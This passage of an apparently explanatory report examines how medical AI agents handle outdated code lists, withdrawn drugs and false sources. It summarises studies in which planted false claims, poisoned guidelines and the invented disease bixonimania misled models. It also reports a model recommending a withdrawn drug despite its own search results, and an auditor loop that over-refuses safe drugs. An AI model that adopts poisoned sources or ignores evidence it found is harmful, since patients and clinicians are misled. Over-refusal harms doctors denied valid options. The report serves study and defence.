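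When Vladika and colleagues added the first PubMed result, F1 rose by 0.03 to 0.16 for all five models they tested this way. Qwen 2.5, the smallest of the five, had the lowest score from memory and the highest with an abstract. Even with the abstract, the models scored only 0.35 to 0.42. The researchers describe no filter for date, so the abstract may sometimes have been the outdated review itself. They propose ranking results by recency and quality.

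The eight models came out between August 2023 and January 2025, so their scores may not apply to current ones. The questions are public, so anyone could repeat the test.

### How ICD-10-CM changes

Code lists change on announced dates, which makes outdated entries easier to find. CMS and the National Center for Health Statistics run the committee that maintains the American code sets. The committee takes proposals and discusses them in public, and the health department then makes the final decision, according to CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee*. The public could comment until April 17 on changes discussed in March 2026 and planned for that October.

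A proposed code change can circulate for months and never take effect. The list proposed in April 2026 would have deleted C75.9, the code for a cancer of an unspecified endocrine gland. DecisionHealth's *CMS finalizes 190 new ICD-10-CM codes, deletes and revises others* (2026) reports that the final list of June 5 kept C75.9 and added six codes for a history of gender transition that were not in the April list. An agent that finds the April list on the web could reject a valid code and miss the six new ones.

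Many of the 190 codes the final release added are narrow. According to ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*, 33 cover pregnancies that continue after the loss of a twin, and 17 cover poisoning with one group of solvents.

"Deleted" is a slightly misleading word for the 30 codes on the release's deletion list. KZA's *FY 2027 ICD-10-CM Update* (2026), a guide from a coding consultancy, counts 21 entries that disappeared from the file and 15 codes that became headings, which hospitals can no longer bill. The totals agree if six of the 21 entries were already headings. (KZA's text says that only five codes became headings, but that number can't be squared with 30.)

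The program has to check that a code is billable as well as that it exists, because an update can turn a billable code into a heading for longer codes. Until September 30, 2026, a hospital could bill I42.0 for dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease in which the heart enlarges and weakens. I42.0 is still on the list, but according to HCC Buddy, a website for medical coders, only the longer codes beneath it (I42.00, I42.01 and I42.09) are now billable.

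M72.2 seems to have become a heading too, since ACDIS lists three new codes that begin with it. All three stand for plantar fascial fibromatosis, a thickening of the tissue in the sole. If software repairs incomplete codes by adding a digit, it could turn M72.2 for plantar fasciitis in the right foot into M72.21, which is now the code for a different disease. The correct code is M67.A01.

The release also revised the official descriptions of four codes without changing their numbers. An agent with an old copy would return a valid code with outdated wording, and checking that the code exists can't detect this.

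### The newest list is not always the right one

The correct code list depends on the date of the visit. For inpatients, CMS's *October 2026 (2027 File) Update of the International Classification of Diseases* (2026) uses the discharge date, so a patient admitted on September 28 and discharged on October 2 gets codes from the new list. An agent that always searches the newest list will make mistakes when it codes older records, such as those in a study of patients from several years.

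The software that checks claims can also be out of date. CMS gave its contractors until October 5 to install the update, so a refused claim in early October does not prove that the code was wrong. CMS's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2026) acknowledges that the usual order of instructions delays the installation of the code files, and tells the contractor to keep a way of installing them separately.

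Hospitals can quite easily test whether their copy of the diagnosis codes is up to date. CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026) provides separate tables of new and invalid codes. If an agent's search tool finds the new codes and no longer offers the invalid ones for billing, its copy is probably current.

### SNOMED CT has several current editions

Two hospitals can disagree about a SNOMED CT code even if one has the latest international edition and the other has the latest American one. The international edition comes out monthly (National Library of Medicine, 2026), while the American edition comes out in March and September. According to the library's announcement, the March 2026 American release used international content from January. By the end of August, that content was more than seven months old.

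In June 2026, SNOMED International withdrew the concept "End-stage renal disease" (46177005) and its subconcepts as outdated and replaced them with "Chronic kidney disease stage 5" (433146000) and its subconcepts. The change involved 43 concepts, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT June 2026 International Edition* (2026). In July 2026, the code 46177005 was therefore deprecated in the international edition but still active in the American edition. A program that checks codes has to use the hospital's edition, even when a newer one exists.

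The old term will stay common in medical text for a long time, so models will probably keep producing its code. In the study by Born and colleagues, deprecated codes made up about 4% of the distinct SNOMED CT codes that models wrote from memory. These codes are easy to fix because the release lists their replacements, which a program can substitute automatically.

Only a small part of the vocabulary changes at a time. The American additions to SNOMED CT gained 328 concepts and lost 89 in September 2025, in an edition with 382,170 active concepts, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Managed Service* (2025). ICD-10-CM lost 30 codes in 2026, fewer than one in 2,000. Using a year-old list would barely change the score on a test of randomly chosen codes, but a clinic that treats feet, hearts or kidneys would notice the difference on the first day.

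### Drugs that have left the market

Drug warnings can come out at any time, and reference pages can take a long time to include them. Rayeed and colleagues report that in a 2014 study by Hwang, Bourgeois and Seeger, more than a third of Wikipedia's drug articles still had no update a year after an FDA safety warning. Editors may be faster or slower now. An agent that reads an article that hasn't been updated gets old information, even if it has just fetched the page.

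In *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) tested whether a live search helps models answer. They used DrugBank, a drug database, to write 103 multiple-choice questions. In each, the most plausible answer is a drug that regulators have banned, that has left the market, or that carries a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. One is rofecoxib, a painkiller its maker withdrew in 2004 because of risks to the heart and blood vessels.

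Five open models first answered on their own. Then each model worked through a loop in which it played several roles:

1. As a clinician, it chooses a treatment from the four options.
2. It extracts the name of the drug and the condition from its answer.
3. As an auditor, it searches the web for bans, withdrawals and safety alerts, and marks the drug safe or unsafe.
4. If the drug is unsafe, the clinician tries again without it, up to three times. If no safe option remains, the model declines to answer.

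The table shows how often each model chose the expected drug, and the unsafe rate that Osama and colleagues report.

| Model | Expected drug, alone | Expected drug, with auditor | Unsafe rate, alone | Unsafe rate, with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.1% | 34.0% | 99.0% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.2% | 31.1% | 98.1% | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.7% | 31.1% | 94.2% | 40.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.6% | 28.2% | 90.3% | 35.9% |
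| Falcon 3 7B | 84.5% | 26.2% | 99.0% | 35.9% |

The paper reports that unsafe answers fell by about 53%, but that figure matches only the smallest drop, measured in percentage points. On average, the rate fell from 96% to 38%, a drop of 58 points, or about 61% in relative terms.

The unsafe rate also appears to count every definite answer, whichever option the model chose. An answer would therefore count as unsafe even if the loop had correctly replaced rofecoxib with a safe painkiller. The share of answers with the expected drug avoids this problem, and it fell from an average of 86% to 30%.

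It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the search. On their own, the models were told to explain why the correct option was correct and to finish with its letter, whereas in the loop they were allowed to say that no option was safe. Letting the models decline, without giving them search, might have prevented many of the unsafe answers, but Osama and colleagues did not test this.

### What the auditor's results leave out

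Every question had an unsafe expected answer, so a program that refused all 103 would have had a perfect unsafe rate. The test can't measure how often the auditor rejects a safe drug, and in practice that rate could matter more than the one it does measure. Suppose one recommendation in a thousand names a withdrawn drug, and the auditor catches 60% of those but also rejects 5% of safe drugs. Out of 10,000 recommendations, it would stop six of the ten withdrawn drugs and about 500 safe ones, so doctors would soon learn to ignore it.

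Some of the refusals that the test rewards may be mistakes. Doctors still prescribe many drugs with boxed warnings when the benefit to a particular patient outweighs the risk. Osama and colleagues do not report how many of their 97 different drugs were banned or withdrawn and how many only had a warning. For drugs that only had a warning, a useful system would give the warning and let the doctor decide.

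The opposite error is built into the auditor's instructions, which include the verdict "safe" with the reason "No withdrawal status found". A missing mention is weak evidence of safety, as the coverage figures for drug references showed. Rofecoxib's famous withdrawal is easy to find, but a search may miss a single country's ban on an obscure drug. A more accurate verdict would be "No notice found", with the sources searched and the date. Missed notices may explain some of the unsafe answers that got through, and technical failures may explain others, since 14 to 26% of the calls to the loop's components failed.

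The paper also describes the auditor's search inconsistently, as a web search in one place and as calls to DrugBank in another. If the auditor used DrugBank, it searched the database the questions came from, and its results on the open web could be worse.

Osama and colleagues also tried a few questions on commercial models with web search and extended reasoning switched on. GPT-5.3 chose rofecoxib for chronic osteoarthritis even though its search results showed that the drug had been withdrawn and its answer acknowledged this. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose oral bromfenac, another painkiller, while noting that the drug is now mainly known in a different form. Oral bromfenac is off the market, but doctors still prescribe the eye drops, so an auditor that looks up only the drug's name could wrongly accept the oral form or wrongly reject the eye drops.

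These are single conversations, so they give no error rate. The models may also have treated the questions as an exam and looked for the intended option. But the conversations do help separate outdated information from other causes of error. Rofecoxib left the market about twenty years before these models existed, and GPT-5.3's search returned the right fact, so a later training date or a more recent source would not have helped.

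### What a dated citation can settle

Dates are more useful for checking some kinds of sources than others, and they are very useful for code lists. If a record gives the code list's release and the date of the visit, a program can check whether that was the right release for that date, and anyone can repeat the check years later. This check doesn't show whether the code fits the patient.

The date an agent fetched a web page may not show how old the content is. A Wikipedia article fetched today can contain a paragraph last revised before an FDA warning. The date of the last edit is only a little more useful, because that edit may have changed only punctuation. To find out whether the article mentions a warning, a reader has to look for it in the text.

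A paper's publication date is reliable, but it doesn't show whether the paper was later replaced or retracted. The 2011 review on antibiotics was replaced by a new version in 2019, and its text can't show that. The same is true of a guideline that has been replaced. PubMed marks retracted papers, but an agent that fetches only the abstract's text may not receive the mark. Agents therefore need to look up whether a paper has been retracted or replaced, both when they first cite it and when someone reuses the label.

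Old evidence can still be right. Two thirds of the topics that Cochrane reviewed more than once kept the same verdict. A rule that rejects every source over five years old would discard many correct answers, particularly for rare diseases, where there may be no newer study.

Dates are most useful for deciding which labels to redo. Ghasemnejad and colleagues classified 10,211 of their HPO terms with the vocabulary's May 2025 release. They added the other 441 later and classified them on November 20, 2026, with the September 2026 release. The combined list mixes definitions, and probably literature, from different times. A laboratory can use the release dates to find terms whose definition or place in the hierarchy has changed since they were classified.

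New literature is harder to track. If a treatment now lets affected infants survive, a feature might no longer belong in the most severe tier even though its HPO entry hasn't changed. Ghasemnejad and colleagues recommend rerunning the agent with each HPO release. This would catch such changes if new abstracts report them. A rerun is cheap, but experts would still have to review any changed labels.

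## What if the source is false, or the model ignores a correct one?

An agent that looks a term up in a false source can do worse than it would have done from memory. In a June 2026 test of seven models, adding one false sentence to the prompt made them abandon about half of the answers they had got right without it. Models can also answer wrongly when the prompt contains a correct passage. Making them rely more on their sources reduces this error but makes them more likely to be misled by false ones.

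### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, a Swedish team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a disease called bixonimania. It supposedly caused sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two posts about it on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post studies before peer review.

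Anyone who read the papers could tell they were fake. At least one contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", the university does not exist, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

By April 2024, chatbots were presenting bixonimania as a real disease. Microsoft's Copilot called it "intriguing and relatively rare", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some answers responded to questions that named bixonimania, and others to questions that only described discolored eyelids. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions, then bixonimania once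 she had ruled those out.

She attributes the result mainly to the web text that developers use to train models. But only a few months passed between the posts and the answers, and developers usually finish collecting training text well before they release a model. So live web search probably supplied at least some of the answers, in which case looking things up caused the error.

Scientists then cited the fake papers. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org, traces one citation to three researchers in India who published in the journal *Cureus*. The journal retracted their paper on March 30, 2026. Its notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), lists three irrelevant references as the reason, including one to "a fictitious disease", and adds that the authors disagree with the decision. *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026, and the preprint server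 has since removed both fake papers.

Bixonimania would pass any existence check that counts a web page as evidence. It would also pass a support check, because the preprints support the claims that chatbots made about it. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests whether models abstain on made-up terms, discards any candidate term that appears in a very large collection of web text. This is a sensible way to find terms that nobody uses, but a term that appears on the web can still be made up. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) studies invented terms with no established definition. A search for such a term can return little except what its inventor wrote.

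The experiment was a demonstration and doesn't provide an error rate, because the published accounts don't give the number of questions asked or how often bixonimania came up. Repeating it today wouldn't provide one either, since a search for the name now also finds articles about the hoax.

### One false claim, or true and false claims together

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, measured how false context affects answers to 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. In one setup, they gave the model a single false sentence supporting one of the wrong options. For example, the sentence might cite a hospital protocol that classifies fever, flank pain and blood in the urine as a kidney infection, when the right answer is something else. In the other, they gave the model a true sentence for the right option and a false sentence for every wrong one.

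The failure rate is the percentage of a model's correct answers without added context that became wrong when the context was added. Averaged over 11 configurations of the seven models, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% with one false claim, and the failure rate was 51.5%. With mixed claims, accuracy was 70.5% and the failure rate was 18.7%.

The table shows the results by model. For the commercial models, it gives the version with more reasoning.

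| Model | Right, no added context | Right, one false claim | Failure rate, one false claim | Failure rate, mixed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 53.0% | 36.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 47.5% | 39.9% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5% | 29.9% | 65.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.6% | 37.2% | 54.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6% | 30.6% | 59.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 41.1% |
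| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 22.2% | 65.1% | 52.0% |

With mixed claims, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed far less often than the small open models. With a single false claim, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still did much better than the small models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed as often as MedGemma, a small medical model. Gemini had the highest accuracy without added context. More reasoning did not reliably help. It lowered the failure rate of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by about three points each but raised that of Flash-Lite from 37.5% to 54.0%.

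The average failure rate was 69.5% for false claims attributed to a guideline, discharge note or protocol and 65.2% for unattributed ones, but only 18.5% for those attributed to the patient. Invented exceptions, such as a made-up contraindication, misled the models more often (64.1%) than irrelevant details about the case (20.9%).

These rates are probably somewhat too high. The prompt didn't warn the models that the added sentence might be false, and people taking an exam normally accept the facts they are given. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the questions and judged that the original answer was still the best one in 84% of cases and that the added sentence was clearly false in 73%, so some of the failures may be defensible. A model wrote the false sentences to support wrong answers, and the test doesn't measure how often an ordinary search returns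 something as misleading.

### Invented terms in patient cases

The false information can also be in the patient's record. Omar, Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-model assurance analysis* by writing 300 short patient cases with one invented detail in each. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives examples, including a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". One model's answer described the invented Helkand disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhea.

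The six models elaborated on the invented detail in 50 to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate. The warning lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, a newer model, adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a warning in the prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%, lower than GPT-4o's rate with the warning. GPT-5 could evidently treat the details as doubtful, but usually did not do so without the warning.

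*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the 2025 study as one that doesn't imitate real use, because the researchers misled the models deliberately. Few doctors invent a blood test, but a garbled abbreviation or a dictation error can also produce a meaningless term that a coding system has to handle. A model that treats Helkand disease as real can't find a code for it, so it may assign the code for a real bowel disorder, which would pass any check that the code exists and is correctly formatted.

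False advice in a realistic note is harder to spot than an invented name. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in which Omar and another team took real discharge summaries and added one false recommendation to each. One recommendation told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. The researchers conclude that how a claim is worded affects the models more than whether it is true.

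### When a correct source loses

The *MedMisBench* results also allow an estimate of how often a model stays wrong when its prompt contains the right answer. GPT-5.4 got 18.7% of the questions wrong without added context. With mixed claims, it lost 4.2% of its right answers, which alone would have lowered its accuracy to 77.9%. Its accuracy was actually 85.0%, so it must have corrected about 7.1 percentage points of the original 18.7, or 38% of its wrong answers, and stayed wrong on the other 62%. The same calculation gives 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

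The prompt also contained a false sentence for each wrong option, so these models may not simply have been sticking to what they remembered. Other results in medicine are similarly hard to interpret. In the drug test by Rayeed and colleagues, small open models answered 13% of contraindication questions wrongly even though the passage named the right disease, and GPT-5.3 recommended rofecoxib even after its own search had shown that the drug had been withdrawn.

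A model can also pass over a correct source because of where it appears. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, gave 21 models 500 hospital cases, each with an authentic guideline and a version containing a single harmful or misleading change, such as a deleted drug warning. Asked to pick the more trustworthy version, the models picked the altered one in 40.6% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

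The models' choices depended more on the order of the two versions than on their content. They picked the first version 73% of the time. They chose correctly in 82.3% of cases when the authentic version came first, but in only 36.7% when it came second. In two thirds of the wrong choices, they described the two versions as equivalent. The best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, chose correctly 78.2% of the time.

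Most of the 21 models were small or already old, and they had no option to abstain. Labels seemed to affect their choices more than content did, since they rarely chose a guideline marked as out of date (11.9%) but often chose one that was missing a warning (61.7%). These two figures are approximate because the case counts in the breakdown add up to about 12,000, while the study had 10,500 cases.

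### Why the two failures pull against each other

An earlier study, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), altered facts such as drug doses in retrieved text and compared the models' answers with those they had given without it. Models were more likely to adopt a false value when it was closer to the truth and when they had been less confident in their original answer. Both tendencies are reasonable, but neither protects a model from a plausible false value when it doesn't know the correct one.

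Always following a source can reduce a model's total errors but introduce some new ones. Suppose a model's memory is right for 70% of 1,000 terms, its source is right for 95%, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. Both are right for 665 terms, only the source for 285, only the memory for 35, and neither for 15. The model makes 300 errors if it always follows its memory and 50 if it always follows the source, but it would have got 35 of those 50 terms right from memory.

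Now suppose the source is right only 60% of the time, because the terms are obscure or someone has planted false pages. Following the source produces 400 errors, and the model would do better to rely on its memory. No fixed level of trust in the source suits both situations. For each term, the model should follow either the source or its memory, whichever is more likely to be right, but it often can't tell which one that is.

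Bixonimania, an invented disease, is the extreme case, because a model whose training data didn't include the name has nothing to check the source against. The same is true of a real disease that doctors first described last month. In both cases, the model finds a few recent pages about an unfamiliar condition.

Following the source faithfully can be dangerous. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tests models on medical evidence in which nonsense words, everyday objects or known poisons replace the treatment. A model that reports such evidence accurately would state that a poison works as a treatment, but to reject the evidence it must rely on the memory that retrieval was supposed to replace.

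Warning models about false context may also make them less accurate when no context is added. Zhou and colleagues told three models that the added context might be false and to ignore it if it conflicted with accepted knowledge. The failure rate with one false claim fell by 10 to 14 percentage points, but it was still 28.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's accuracy on questions without added context also dropped, from 85.3% to 81.5%, while the other two models changed little. This is weak evidence that warnings reduce accuracy, since the test had only 600 questions and only one model was affected.

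### Remedies, and what they cost new and rare diseases

A search program can rank sources by authority, with official code lists and drug labels first, then journals, then preprints and blogs. This would have kept the original bixonimania pages near the bottom, but it would not have helped with the *Cureus* paper before its retraction. The program also has to judge authority by where it fetched the text, because official-sounding falsehoods misled the models in *MedMisBench* most often. Osmanovic Thunström gave her fake author a university because she expected models to rank universities highly.

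If models favor whichever source comes first, as they did in the guideline test, a good ranking helps even when the model uses the sources poorly, but a bad ranking does more damage. Ranking also puts new diseases at a disadvantage, because they usually appear first in case reports and preprints, which rank low. For a very rare disease, a case report may be the best evidence available.

A stricter check is to require independent confirmation. Bixonimania appeared in two blog posts, two preprints and a journal citation, but all five led back to one team. A program therefore has to follow the references to see whether the sources have separate origins, rather than just count documents.

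There is some evidence that checking a claim against further sources works. Zhou and colleagues gave two Gemini models a search tool and had them verify their sources on a set of 93 very hard questions. One false claim overturned 22 of the 27 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had got right without search, but only 5 of 31 with it. Flash-Lite improved less, from 18 of 23 to 11 of 27. The samples are small, but the difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro is too large to be chance.

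Such checks take time. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* cites another medical system, MedROAD V2, in which mandatory web checks cut hallucinations from about 10% to 3% but made answers take three to five times as long. The checks cause a more serious problem with new diseases. The first report of a disease has no independent confirmation, so a rule requiring two separate sources would reject it until a second team published. Independent sources may also be scarce for rare diseases, because the same few specialists may have written most of the papers.

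The easiest remedy is to look the term up in an official label set before searching the web. Editors decide what goes into SNOMED CT, ICD-10-CM and the HPO, so a blog post can't add a disease to them. Bixonimania and serum neurostatin should both fail this check. No published study appears to have measured how well it works on invented terms. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the closest evidence, a study in which Alber and colleagues compared models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and their relationships. The comparison caught 91.9% of the unsafe answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

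Nearly one alarm in five was therefore false. The share would probably be much higher in a check for invented terms, because real notes contain few invented diseases but many misspellings, local abbreviations and informal names that no official list includes. New diseases would also fail the check until the list's next release, which can be six months away for the American edition of SNOMED CT. A missing term is a reason to abstain and ask a person, but it doesn't prove that the disease doesn't exist. The check also can't catch a false claim about a real disease, such as an invented contraindication, because every term in the claim is on the list.
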